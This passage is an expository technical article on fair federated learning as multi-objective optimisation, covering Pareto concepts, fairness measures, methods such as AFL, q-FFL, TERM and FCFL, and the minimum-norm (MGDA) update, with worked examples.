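# Multi-objective optimisation for fair federated learning: computing an update that helps every client, and what it costs

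## What does it mean to treat every client as a separate objective?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the clients that own them, such as phones or hospitals. A central server coordinates the training but never receives the raw data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, together with federated averaging (FedAvg), an algorithm that researchers still use as a baseline. FedAvg minimises the average loss over all the clients' data, where a loss measures how badly the model's predictions fit. The average can fall while some clients' losses rise, so a round of training can leave a client with a worse model than it had before. Multi-objective methods treat each client's loss as a separate objective and look for changes to the model that lower all of them together.

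### One round of federated averaging

Write w for the model, a vector of n parameters. There are K clients, and client k holds N_k of the N training examples. Its loss f_k(w) is the average loss of the model on its own examples. FedAvg aims to minimise

f(w) = λ_1 f_1(w) + … + λ_K f_K(w), with λ_k = N_k / N.

A round begins when the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains its copy by stochastic gradient descent. It splits its examples into small batches and, for each batch, moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, which points in the direction where the loss increases fastest. After one or more passes through its data, the client uploads its model w_k. The server averages the uploaded models, weighting each by its client's number of examples, and starts the next round from the average.

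The long spell of local training saves communication. McMahan and colleagues had phones in mind, with an upload rate of about a megabyte per second and owners who would allow training only while the phone was charging on unmetered wi-fi. They needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with synchronised gradient descent. If every client takes part and takes just one step of size η on all its data, averaging models and averaging gradients come to the same thing:

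λ_1 (w − η g_1) + … + λ_K (w − η g_K) = w − η (λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_K g_K),

where g_k is the client gradient, the gradient of f_k at the shared model w. The server has then made an ordinary gradient step on f.

With more than one local step, the identity no longer holds, because from the second step on each client computes gradients at its own model. The server receives only the total displacement w − w_k, which it uses in place of the gradient. *FDA-Opt* (2025) explains that this vector is called a pseudo-gradient because it isn't obtained by differentiating a loss. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) proved convergence for several server-side optimisers that use averaged pseudo-gradients. How well a pseudo-gradient approximates the gradient depends on how far the client moves from w. In *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026) measured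 the angle between the two while twenty clients trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The median cosine (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.85 in the first round and 0.28 in the sixtieth.

### How an average step can raise a client's loss

If the clients had all drawn their examples at random from one pool, each f_k would be a noisy copy of f and the client gradients would roughly agree. In practice, clients hold different kinds of data, so their gradients can disagree. For example, a client whose photographs include no trucks can lower its loss by making the model less likely to predict "truck" for any picture, while a client with many trucks needs the opposite change to the same parameters. *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging* (2021) defines a conflict between clients i and j as a negative inner product of their gradients,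 g_i · g_j < 0.

Whether such a conflict hurts anyone depends on the step the server takes. Suppose it moves from w to w − ηd. To first order, client k's loss changes by −η g_k · d, so a negative inner product between the client's gradient and the server's direction means a rising loss. Wang, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *CRAFT*, reserve the word conflict for this second case. For the weighted average d = λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_K g_K, the inner product is

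g_k · d = λ_k ‖g_k‖² + (the sum of λ_j g_k · g_j over all other clients j).

The first term is the client's own pull on the average and is never negative. The client loses when the others' opposition outweighs it.

Suppose two clients have equal weights and gradients g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (−3, 2). Their average gradient is d = (−1, 1), and g_1 · d = −1. A step against d with small step size η therefore raises the first client's loss by about η and lowers the second's by about 5η, so the average loss falls by about 2η. The direction (1, 2) is a common descent direction. It has inner product 1 with both gradients, so a small step against it lowers both losses. However, when scaled to the same length as d, it lowers the average loss by only about 0.63η.

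Conflict between pairs of clients is a poor guide to whether averaging harms any of them. Gwardys and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among five clients, each holding two classes that no other client had. On average, 99% of client pairs conflicted in a round, yet the weighted average had a negative inner product with some client's pseudo-gradient in only 6% of rounds. (The server in these runs was using UPGrad, a rule that removes conflicts; when it used the plain average, this happened in one round in 900.) However, the pseudo-gradients that reach the server mostly fail to show the harm averaging does. When the researchers evaluated the clients' actual training losses in twelve of the rounds, a step along the average raised at least one client's loss every time. On a milder split among twenty clients, it raised the losses of about eight in a typical round.

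A conflict between clients does not prove that averaging went wrong. *ORDERS* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a one-parameter model stands at w = 1 and two clients propose the changes +1 and −3. The proposals point in opposite directions, but their average, −1, takes the model to w = 0, the minimum of the overall objective. Any unequal weighting misses it. The losses f_1 = ½(w − 2)² and f_2 = ½(w + 2)² produce these proposals if each client trains all the way to its own minimum. With these losses, the step to w = 0 minimises the average loss, but it raises the first client's loss from 0.5 to 2 while lowering the second's from 4.5 to 2. We can't use the average loss to decide whether this is a good step, because the dispute is about whether the average is the right thing to minimise.

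### Dominance, optimality and stationarity

Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020), in *FedMGDA+*, whose journal version appeared in 2022, were the first to write federated learning explicitly as the minimisation of a vector,

(f_1(w), f_2(w), …, f_K(w)),

with one entry per client. Two vectors of losses need not be comparable: one model may suit client 1 better and the other client 2. What replaces "smaller" is dominance. A model u dominates a model w if no client has a higher loss under u and at least one client has a lower one. A model is *Pareto optimal* if no other model dominates it, so that any gain for one client costs another something. It is *weakly Pareto optimal* if no other model lowers every client's loss at once. The loss vectors of all the Pareto-optimal models make up the Pareto front.

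These definitions compare a model with every other conceivable model. The remaining one needs only the gradients at the model itself. A model is *Pareto stationary* if there are weights λ_k, none negative and summing to one, for which

λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_K g_K = 0.

Sampaio (2025) proves in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* that this is equivalent to having no common descent direction. If the weighted gradients cancel, then for any d the weighted sum of the numbers g_k · d is zero, so they cannot all be positive. The converse is Gordan's theorem, a classical result on systems of linear inequalities.

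In the two-client example, every w from −2 to 2 is Pareto optimal, since any move that helps one client hurts the other. The clients' gradients are w − 2 and w + 2. Inside the interval they have opposite signs, so some pair of positive weights makes their weighted sum zero. At either end one gradient is zero, and giving it all the weight does the same. Outside the interval both gradients have the same sign, and moving towards the interval helps both clients.

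For differentiable losses, every Pareto-optimal model is weakly Pareto optimal, because a model that lowered every loss would dominate it. Every weakly Pareto-optimal model is also Pareto stationary, because a common descent direction would lead to a model with every loss lower. Neither converse holds in general. For example, if one client's loss is constant, no model can lower every loss, so every model is weakly Pareto optimal, however high the other clients' losses are.

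A convex loss is bowl-shaped, with no local minima other than global ones. If all the client losses are convex, every Pareto-stationary model w is weakly Pareto optimal. The weights that cancel the gradients at w also make w a minimum of the weighted sum of losses. A model with a lower loss for every client would have a lower weighted sum, so no such model exists. If the losses are strictly convex, with no flat stretches, the weighted sum has only one minimum and stationarity implies full Pareto optimality. *Point Convergence Analysis of the Accelerated Gradient Method for Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) lists this case alongside the others.

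Deep networks have non-convex losses, for which stationarity guarantees much less. A model is stationary whenever a single client's gradient vanishes, even at a local maximum of that client's loss, because all the weight can go on that client. Yet algorithms for deep networks are designed only to reach stationarity, because Pareto optimality is much harder to achieve. With one client, it is the same as global minimisation, which is already intractable for general non-convex functions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Multi-Objective Learning*, note that finding a Pareto-optimal solution is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Stationarity can at least be approached and checked, since the shortest weighted combination of client gradients has zero length exactly at stationary models, and the minimum-norm method computes that combination in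 every round. But Sampaio shows that, on smooth non-convex losses, a method that uses only losses and gradients needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations in the worst case to bring this length below ε.

Stationarity also does not determine how loss is distributed among the clients. In the example above, w = 2 gives the two clients losses of 0 and 8, and w = 0 gives them 2 each. Both models are Pareto optimal, so choosing between them requires a separate measure of fairness.

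### Fixed weights and the parts of the front they miss

The oldest way to handle several objectives is scalarisation, which means choosing weights λ_k in advance and minimising the weighted sum of the losses. FedAvg does this with weights set by the sizes of the clients' datasets. It is gradient descent on the weighted sum when clients take one full local step per round, but it minimises only something near that sum when they take more. For convex losses, Hu and colleagues describe this target as a blend between minimising the weighted sum and letting every client train to its own minimum, then averaging the results.

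Scalarisation minimises a weighted sum of the clients' losses. If all the weights are positive, any global minimum of the sum is Pareto optimal, and any model at which the sum's gradient vanishes is Pareto stationary by definition. Convergence to a Pareto-stationary model therefore does not distinguish an algorithm from gradient descent with fixed weights. However, fixed weights do not guarantee that no client's loss rises during training. For convex losses, every weakly Pareto-optimal model also minimises some weighted sum. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) concludes that in the convex case no algorithm can beat a well-chosen scalarisation trained to convergence. But the right weights depend on the Pareto front, which is unknown before training.

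Without convexity some models are out of reach for every choice of weights. Three models and two clients are enough to show it.

| Model | Loss of client 1 | Loss of client 2 | Equal-weight average | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

None of the three dominates another. If client 1 has weight λ and client 2 has weight 1 − λ, the weighted loss is 9 − 8λ for model A, 1 + 8λ for model B, and always 6 for C. The smaller of the first two is never above 5, so C never has the lowest weighted loss, although it is the only model that treats the clients alike. Geometrically, minimising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line across the plane of losses until it last touches the attainable region, and that line cannot touch the inside of a dent. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) makes the same point about concave fronts. On a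 smooth front, some weights cancel the gradients at a point inside the dent, but that point is a local maximum of the weighted sum along the front, so gradient descent moves away from it. Minimising the larger of the two losses, a form of Chebyshev scalarisation, selects C. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that the Chebyshev approach is not restricted to convex parts of the front.

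*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proved that even very simple neural networks can have such dents. It studied linear networks with one layer shared by k regression tasks and a separate output layer for each task. When the shared layer has a single unit, the attainable combinations of losses form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces, and weighted sums miss points where the surfaces meet. In the paper's three-task illustration, they miss the balanced point. If the shared layer has at least k units, however, every task can reach its best loss at once, so the front shrinks to a single point, and minimising a weighted sum with any positive weights reaches it. The case against fixed weights is therefore strongest when the model is too small to serve every client. These results apply to federated learning only by analogy, since clients that share one whole model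 have no output layers of their own, and extra capacity will not help two clients that attach different labels to the same picture.

### Clients as objectives and tasks as objectives

Yang and colleagues study a second problem with almost the same name, in which each client cares about several tasks. For instance, an online shop may want a recommendation model that accounts for price, brand and delivery speed, with customer groups that weigh different subsets of these. Yang and colleagues arrange the losses in a table with one row per task and one column per client, and use a second table of zeros and ones to mark which tasks matter to which client. If each client has exactly one objective and shares it with no other client, this setup reduces to the vector of client losses.

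At the other extreme, all clients share all the tasks, and each entry of the vector is one task's loss averaged over the clients. A common descent direction for that vector lowers the average loss on every task, but it can still raise every loss of a particular client, for the same reason that FedAvg can. The traffic also differs, because in the algorithms of Yang and colleagues a client uploads one update for each of its tasks, whereas with clients as objectives it uploads a single update, as in FedAvg.

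In their survey *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning*, Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry (2025) use "multi-objective federated learning" to mean using multi-objective methods to improve a federated system, and "federated multi-objective learning" to mean using a federated system to solve a problem that already had several objectives. They warn that authors use the label "multi-task" inconsistently, sometimes for clients that differ only in their data. They place the 2020 formulation of Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues in the first branch, at the level of the server's aggregation step, in a category they call "clients as objectives". Another category at that level covers aggregation by system-wide criteria, such as overall accuracy traded off against a fairness score. These criteria are generally not differentiable in the model's parameters, so methods that use them rely on heuristics or reformulate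 the aggregation step. Client losses are differentiable, and the server already receives an approximate gradient of each one every round.

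## When is a Pareto-optimal model a fair one?

People use the word "fair" for two different properties of a shared model. One is Pareto optimality, where no client could do better without another doing worse. The other is performance fairness, where the model is similarly accurate for all clients. A model can have either property without the other. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) aimed for performance fairness. They tried to make accuracy more uniform rather than identical, because clients' data vary too much for identical accuracy to make sense.

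Suppose the model has a single parameter t, and two clients have the losses

f_1(t) = t² and f_2(t) = 4(1 − t)².

Client 1 is best off at t = 0 and client 2 at t = 1. As in the earlier example with two quadratic losses, every t between 0 and 1, inclusive, is Pareto optimal. At t = 0, client 1 has a loss of 0 and client 2 a loss of 4. The average loss is lowest at t = 0.8, where the losses are 0.64 and 0.16. The larger of the two losses is lowest at t = 2/3, where both are about 0.44. Outside the interval, at t = 2, both clients have a loss of 4. That model treats them alike, but every Pareto-optimal model is better for at least one of them and worse for neither.

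A method that takes only small steps, each lowering both losses, stops soon after it enters the interval. If it starts at t = −1, it ends near t = 0, and if it starts at t = 1.5, it ends near t = 1. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang (2024), in *AdaFed*, object that such a method may stop anywhere on the Pareto front, and propose a direction along which larger losses fall faster. Most alternatives instead change the objective so that its minimum is the preferred point on the front.

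### Measuring performance fairness

Let a_k be the model's test accuracy on client k's data and ā the mean over the K clients. Four measures are common:

- the accuracy spread, σ = √( (1/K) Σ (a_k − ā)² );
- the worst-10% accuracy, the mean of a_k over the tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy;
- Jain's index, J = (Σ a_k)² / (K Σ a_k²), which runs from 1/K, when one client has all the accuracy, to 1, when all clients have the same;
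- the angle to the uniform vector, θ = arccos( Σ a_k / (√K √(Σ a_k²)) ), which is zero when all accuracies are equal.

The last two carry the same information. The mean of the a_k² equals ā² + σ², so

J = cos² θ = 1 / (1 + (σ/ā)²) and tan θ = σ/ā.

Both therefore measure the spread relative to the mean. We can also use the identity to check published tables. On an uneven split of handwritten characters, Mohajer Hamidi and Yang report a mean accuracy of 92.21% and a spread of 7.56 points for their method. These figures imply an angle of 4.7°, but the published angle is 9.44°. Averaging over five random seeds can hardly explain a factor of two.

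None of these measures is safe to read alone, as three invented models for two clients show.

| Accuracies | Mean | Spread | Jain's index | Angle | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20% | 20% | 0 | 1.00 | 0° | 20% |
| 20%, 36% | 28% | 8 | 0.92 | 15.9° | 20% |
| 60%, 80% | 70% | 10 | 0.98 | 8.1° | 60% |

The third model is the least fair by spread, although both clients would choose it over either of the others. By Jain's index and by the angle, it ranks between the first model and the second, with the first ranked fairest. It ranks first by the lower of the two clients' accuracies, and the other two models tie on that measure.

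The same thing happens with trained models. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, with 50 clients. TERM, a method that puts exponentially more weight on high losses, reduced the spread from FedAvg's 6.40 points to 5.98, but it also lowered accuracy at every level they reported (the mean, the worst tenth of clients and the best tenth). AFL, which minimises the largest client loss, reduced the spread to 4.90. The worst tenth gained almost nothing (11.20% to 11.29%), while the best tenth fell from 33.80% to 28.60%.

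Small test sets inflate the spread in accuracy across clients. Rao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Multi-Objective Learning with Controlled Pareto Frontiers*, describe a split of CIFAR-10 that leaves each of 100 clients with 50 test images. If a model had a 70% chance of classifying any client's image correctly, chance alone would produce a spread of about 6.5 points and push the worst-10% accuracy well below 70%.

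### The worst loss

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, began with a doubt about the average. The phones that take part in training are those that happen to be online and charging, so the mixture of data in training may differ from the mixture the model meets in use. Their method, AFL, prepares for every mixture in a set Λ that the designer considers possible:

minimise over w the maximum over λ in Λ of λ_1 f_1(w) + … + λ_K f_K(w).

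If Λ contains all non-negative weights that sum to one, the maximum is reached by putting all the weight on the client with the highest loss, and the objective becomes max_k f_k(w). The training algorithm alternates between a gradient step in w that lowers the weighted loss and a gradient step in λ that raises it, after which it projects λ back onto Λ.

More data do not close the gap between this objective and the average loss. In Mohri and colleagues' proof, two clients see the same single input. Client 1's label is always class 1, and client 2's labels are split evenly between two classes. The model with the lowest average loss gives class 1 a probability of 3/4, which leaves the clients with cross-entropy losses of 0.29 and 0.84. AFL gives it a probability of 1/2, which raises client 1's loss by 0.41 and lowers client 2's by 0.14, so that both are 0.69. No model could bring client 2's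 loss below 0.69, because its labels are evenly split. AFL therefore gives client 2 its best possible model, but client 1 does just as badly even though its labels are perfectly predictable. A high loss can mean that the model neglects a client or that the client's data are hard to predict, and the objective does not distinguish between the two.

Mohri and colleagues call their goal "good-intent fairness", which covers only bias from the training procedure. If the data record discrimination, such as lower salaries for women, AFL will learn it. Their generalisation guarantee also weakens when there are many clients with few examples each, so they suggest treating clusters of clients as the units. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) reports that a straightforward implementation of AFL needs a few hundred thousand rounds, too many for a network of phones, and proposes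 a version that needs less communication.

### Between the average and the worst loss

AFL has no setting between full protection for the worst-off client and none, unless the designer restricts Λ. q-FFL, the proposal of Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, adds a dial by raising each loss to a power:

minimise (1/(q+1)) (λ_1 f_1(w)^(q+1) + … + λ_K f_K(w)^(q+1)), with q ≥ 0.

The gradient of this objective is the sum of λ_k f_k^q g_k, so a client's weight grows with its current loss. Setting q = 0 gives the FedAvg objective, and as q grows the largest loss dominates, as in AFL. With equal λ_k, q = 1 gives losses at least as even as q = 0 does, as measured by their variance, which is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. The minimum for q = 1 has the lowest possible mean square, and its mean can't be below that of the minimum for q = 0, so its variance can't be higher.

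Powers complicate the choice of step size, because they change how quickly the gradient varies. In the algorithm, each client therefore sends two things: the vector f_k^q g_k and the number

h_k = q f_k^(q−1) ‖g_k‖² + L f_k^q,

which bounds how fast the gradient of its powered loss can change near w. The server steps against the sum of the vectors divided by the sum of the h_k. The constant L comes from the step size that works best at q = 0, so one search serves every q. When clients train for several local steps, the algorithm replaces g_k with L times the client's displacement w − w_k, a substitution that its inventors call a heuristic.

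TERM, short for tilted empirical risk minimisation, uses exponentials in place of powers. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, defined it for single examples and for groups of examples. With clients as the groups and a tilt τ, the objective is

minimise (1/τ) log( λ_1 e^(τ f_1(w)) + … + λ_K e^(τ f_K(w)) ).

Each client's weight in the gradient is proportional to λ_k e^(τ f_k). The objective approaches the average loss as τ goes to zero, the largest loss as τ goes to infinity, and the smallest as τ goes to minus infinity. For generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, increasing a positive τ provably never increases the largest loss or the variance of the losses, and never decreases the average. The proofs don't cover deep networks.

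With equal weights, the one-parameter example gives these minima:

| Objective | t | Loss of client 1 | Loss of client 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.800 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| TERM, τ = 1 | 0.747 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 0.716 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| TERM, τ = 10 | 0.682 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| AFL | 0.667 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

All five models are Pareto optimal. Any global minimum of a weighted sum, of q-FFL, or of TERM with a positive tilt is Pareto optimal if every λ_k is positive.

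In q-FFL the relative weight of two clients depends on the ratio of their losses, and in TERM it depends on the difference. Doubling every loss therefore changes TERM's answer but not q-FFL's, while adding 1 to every loss changes q-FFL's but not TERM's. Neither q nor TERM's tilt has a fixed meaning across datasets, so both need tuning. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues chose values of q from 0.001 for lines from Shakespeare to 5 for data from vehicle sensors. At q = 0.001, a client with twice another's loss gets only 0.07% more weight. That difference can hardly explain why the variance of accuracy on Shakespeare fell from 82 to 54, especially as the error bars were 41 and 27. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) shows that if a generalisation bound holds for each group's loss, a bound of the same form holds for TERM at all tilts simultaneously, which gives some theoretical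 support for trying several tilts and keeping one.

q-FFL borrows its form from α-fairness, a family of rules for sharing capacity in communication networks. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) points out that the borrowing leaves out the important case α = 1, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of users' utilities. The corresponding choice, q = −1, would minimise the sum of the logarithms of the losses, which need not be convex even when every loss is.

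### Constraints and cones

Minimising the largest loss can waste improvements that would cost nobody anything. If one model gives two clients losses of 5 and 5 and another gives them 5 and 1, AFL is indifferent between them. Cui, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, remove this indifference with a second stage of training. Their method, FCFL, also covers a different kind of fairness, equal treatment of groups such as races or sexes within one client's data. (They reserve the word "fairness" for this and call similar performance across clients "consistency".) They had in mind hospitals with different patient populations, where a model that treats groups equally overall may not do so at any single hospital. For a yes-or-no prediction, they measure the disparity D_k at client k as the gap between the two groups'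 rates of positive predictions, and they give each client a limit ε_k. The first stage solves

minimise max_k f_k(w), subject to D_k(w) ≤ ε_k for every k.

Call the result w¹. The second stage solves

minimise (1/K) (f_1(w) + … + f_K(w)), subject to f_k(w) ≤ f_k(w¹) and D_k(w) ≤ ε_k for every k.

The second stage lowers the average loss without letting any client's loss rise above its first-stage value. In the small example above, it would move from (5, 5) to (5, 1). In the one-parameter example, it would change nothing, since t = 2/3 is already Pareto optimal. For the first stage, Cui and colleagues replace the maximum loss with δ log Σ e^(f_k/δ), which exceeds the maximum by at most δ log K, and they shrink δ as training converges. Apart from a constant, this is TERM's objective with τ = 1/δ. They put the worst-case stage first because it is hard to move from one Pareto-optimal model to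 another. The result is guaranteed to be a Pareto-optimal min-max model only if both problems are solved exactly. With deep networks, gradient steps approximate these solutions and face the usual difficulties of non-convex optimisation.

Another way to choose a region of the front is to draw a cone around the direction of equality. Rao and colleagues do this in CR-FMOL. With e_0 = (1, …, 1)/√K, their cone of angle C contains the non-negative vectors x for which

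(x · e_0) / ‖x‖ ≥ cos C,

that is, those within an angle C of the uniform vector. They define the cone for the vector of client losses, where a small C forces the losses to be nearly equal. Their algorithm, however, applies it to the weights:

minimise ‖λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_K g_K‖² over λ in the cone, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one.

As C shrinks to zero, a cone on the losses forces the losses to be equal, while a cone on the weights forces the weights to be equal, which is plain averaging. In the one-parameter example, equal losses give t = 2/3 and equal weights give t = 0.8. With C = 15°, one of the angles that Rao and colleagues tried, each weight must lie between 0.37 and 0.63, and the algorithm can stop only at values of t between 0.70 and 0.87, which excludes the model with equal losses. A tighter cone on the weights therefore need not make the losses more equal. After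 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10, the accuracy spread was still above FedAvg's at both angles that Rao and colleagues report.

### Several models instead of one

All these methods choose one point on the front, and some client may be unhappy with any single point. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning*, keep a small number m of models on the server and let each client use the one that suits it best. Their objective is again a worst case:

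minimise over w_1, …, w_m the maximum over clients k of ( min_j f_k(w_j) ).

In the one-parameter example, two models suffice to bring both losses to zero, one at t = 0 and one at t = 1. Neither the maximum nor the minimum is smooth, so the algorithm, FedFew, minimises

μ log Σ_k ( Σ_j e^(−f_k(w_j)/μ) )^(−1),

where a smaller μ gives a closer approximation. In the gradient for model j, client k's weight is a product of two factors. The first is large if the client does badly on all m models, and the second is large if model j fits it better than the others do. The price is that every client trains all m models in every round and uploads m updates.

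Guo and colleagues bound how much worse K clients do, on average, when they share m models than when each uses its own best model. The first term of the bound is ((K − m)/K) Δ, where Δ is the largest extra loss to any client from using another client's best model. The second grows with the square root of m and shrinks as clients have more data. With 100 clients and three models, the number they recommend, the first term is still 0.97 Δ. The bound therefore gives little reason to expect that a few models will be enough, and the argument for three depends on experiments. That argument is plausible when clients fall into a few natural groups, which the bound does not take into account.

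### Inflated losses

Hu and colleagues object that a client can game AFL by overstating its loss. Adding a constant can make the client appear the worst-off, and training then concentrates on it. They say q-FFL has the same problem, though it is less severe when q is small. Suppose client 1 in the one-parameter example reports t² + 1. AFL then moves from t = 2/3 to t = 0.45, where the true losses are 0.20 and 1.20. With q = 1, q-FFL moves from t = 0.72 to t = 0.62, where the true losses are 0.39 and 0.57. If client 1 reports t² + 4, AFL chooses t = 0, which minimises client 1's true loss. Adding a constant doesn't change the average-loss solution, but multiplying a loss does, so a client can game plain averaging too.

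The objection is strongest when Λ contains every possible weighting, which is how Hu and colleagues present AFL. Mohri and colleagues allow a smaller set, and they also propose a penalty on weights that are far from the clients' shares of the data. If the designer caps each weight at 0.8 in the example, client 1 can push the model no further than t = 0.5, where client 2's loss is 1 rather than 4. The cap doesn't change AFL's solution when both clients are honest, because the weights there are 2/3 and 1/3. Choosing a cap is harder with many clients, because a low cap limits both what a liar can gain and how much help a client that really is badly served can receive. The penalty gives weaker protection than a cap, since a large enough lie outweighs it.

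Hu and colleagues' own remedy is to compare each loss with its value in the previous round:

minimise over w the maximum over k of ( f_k(w) − f_k(w_t) ),

where w_t is the current model. A constant added in both rounds cancels. They also scale each client's update to unit length, which cancels multiplication, and can keep each weight within a distance ε of a preset value. None of this prevents a client from sending an update that points in a harmful direction, although the bound on the weights limits how much that update counts.

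An honest client may also have a high loss because its labels are wrong, in which case giving it extra weight harms everyone. Li, Beirami and colleagues simulated 100 annotators of CIFAR-10, of whom 80 assigned labels at random. With a negative tilt of −2 across annotators, TERM gave the high-loss annotators less weight and matched the accuracy of training without them, whereas a positive tilt would have given them more weight. The server can't determine the right sign from the loss alone, because a client with unusual but correct data also has a high loss. The experiments did not include adversaries.

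Subtracting the previous loss also hurts performance fairness, because it discards information about which clients have high losses. If the current model is t = 0 in the one-parameter example, any change raises client 1's loss, so the smallest possible maximum increase is zero. The model therefore stays where it is, and client 2 keeps its loss of 4. For a small step, this rule depends only on the client gradients and leads to the minimum-norm method.

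## How does the minimum-norm method find a direction that helps every client?

Suppose the server moves the model a short distance η against a direction u of length 1. To first order, client k's loss falls by η g_k · u. Whatever the direction, some client gains least, and that client may even lose. The minimum-norm method, usually called the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), picks the direction in which the least-helped client gains most:

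maximise over u the minimum over k of g_k · u, subject to ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

The constraint allows vectors shorter than 1 so that the server can keep the current model when no direction helps every client. For a short step, this approach matches Hu and colleagues' rule of minimising the largest increase in any client's loss.

### From the least-helped client to the shortest vector

It is easier to replace the limit on length with a penalty:

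maximise over d the quantity min_k (g_k · d) − ½‖d‖².

We can see that this gives the same direction by writing d = su, where u has length 1 and its smallest gain is m > 0. The quantity becomes sm − ½s², which is largest at s = m, where it equals ½m². The best d therefore points in the direction with the largest m, and its length ‖d‖ equals that m, which is the rate at which the least-helped client's loss falls per unit of distance moved.

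If the mean of the K gains replaces the minimum, the resulting direction is the plain average of the gradients. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) derives several published rules by combining the gains in other ways. For instance, the geometric mean gives the direction of Nash-MTL, a method based on bargaining theory. MGDA is the extreme case, in which only the smallest gain counts.

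The problem still has n unknowns, one per model parameter, and Cui and colleagues warn that a direct search for d can be tremendously expensive. There is an equivalent problem with only K unknowns. The minimum of K numbers is also their smallest weighted average, so

min_k (g_k · d) = min over λ of (Gλ) · d,

where the weights λ_k are non-negative and sum to one. The penalised quantity is now concave in d and linear in λ, and under these conditions a minimax theorem lets the maximum over d and the minimum over λ change places. For fixed λ, (Gλ) · d − ½‖d‖² is largest at d = Gλ, where it equals ½‖Gλ‖². Since ‖Gλ‖² = λᵀMλ, what remains is the quadratic program

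minimise λᵀMλ, subject to λ_k ≥ 0 and λ_1 + … + λ_K = 1.

Solving the minimum-norm problem gives d = Gλ, the shortest vector in the convex hull of the client gradients. This vector is unique, because if two different vectors were equally short, their midpoint would be shorter. The weights λ need not be unique, since two clients with identical gradients can divide their combined weight in any way.

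Fliege, Vaz and Vicente (2018), in *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization*, derive the weights differently. In the notation used here, they maximise α − ½‖d‖² subject to g_k · d ≥ α for every client. Each λ_k is the Lagrange multiplier of client k's constraint, so it measures how strongly that client limits the common rate of progress α.

Researchers discovered the method more than once. Hu, Ho and Yu credit a 1980 paper by Mukai alongside later work. Fliege and Svaiter's *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization* (2000) presented a method that needs no weights or ranking of the objectives in advance and reduces to ordinary steepest descent when there is only one objective. Désidéri introduced the name MGDA in *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, a 2009 report on engineering design for the French institute INRIA. In that report, MGDA was only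 the first, "cooperative" phase, in which every criterion improves. Once the design reached the Pareto set, the designer could stop or continue with a competitive phase based on a Nash game. Désidéri's *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (2012) proved that the algorithm converges to a Pareto-stationary point. Sener and Koltun's *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) applied the method to deep networks that learn several tasks, and FedMGDA+ later applied it to clients.

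### Why every client gains

Let d be the shortest vector in the hull and pick any client k. A point a fraction t of the way from d to g_k is also in the hull, so it cannot be shorter than d:

‖d + t(g_k − d)‖² = ‖d‖² + 2t d · (g_k − d) + t²‖g_k − d‖² ≥ ‖d‖².

Subtracting ‖d‖², dividing by 2t and letting t shrink to zero gives d · (g_k − d) ≥ 0, or

g_k · d ≥ ‖d‖² for every client k.

The weighted average of g_k · d is (λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_K g_K) · d = ‖d‖². Since no client's g_k · d is below ‖d‖², every client with a positive weight must have g_k · d = ‖d‖², so the losses of these clients all fall at the same rate. The loss of a client with zero weight falls at least as fast, even though its gradient contributes nothing to d.

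The shortest vector is zero exactly at Pareto-stationary models. At any other model ‖d‖² is positive, and d is a common descent direction.

Fiorini, Duvigneau and Désidéri (2014), in *Optimization of an Unsteady System Governed by PDEs*, first project the origin onto the affine hull of the gradients. If the projection lands inside the convex hull, it is d, and all K losses fall at the same rate. Otherwise, they project again, onto the convex hull, and d lies on the hull's boundary.

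The guarantee extends to steps of finite size if the gradients do not change too quickly. Suppose that each g_k changes by at most L times the distance moved. For any step size η up to 1/L,

f_k(w − ηd) ≤ f_k(w) − η g_k · d + ½Lη²‖d‖² ≤ f_k(w) − ½η‖d‖².

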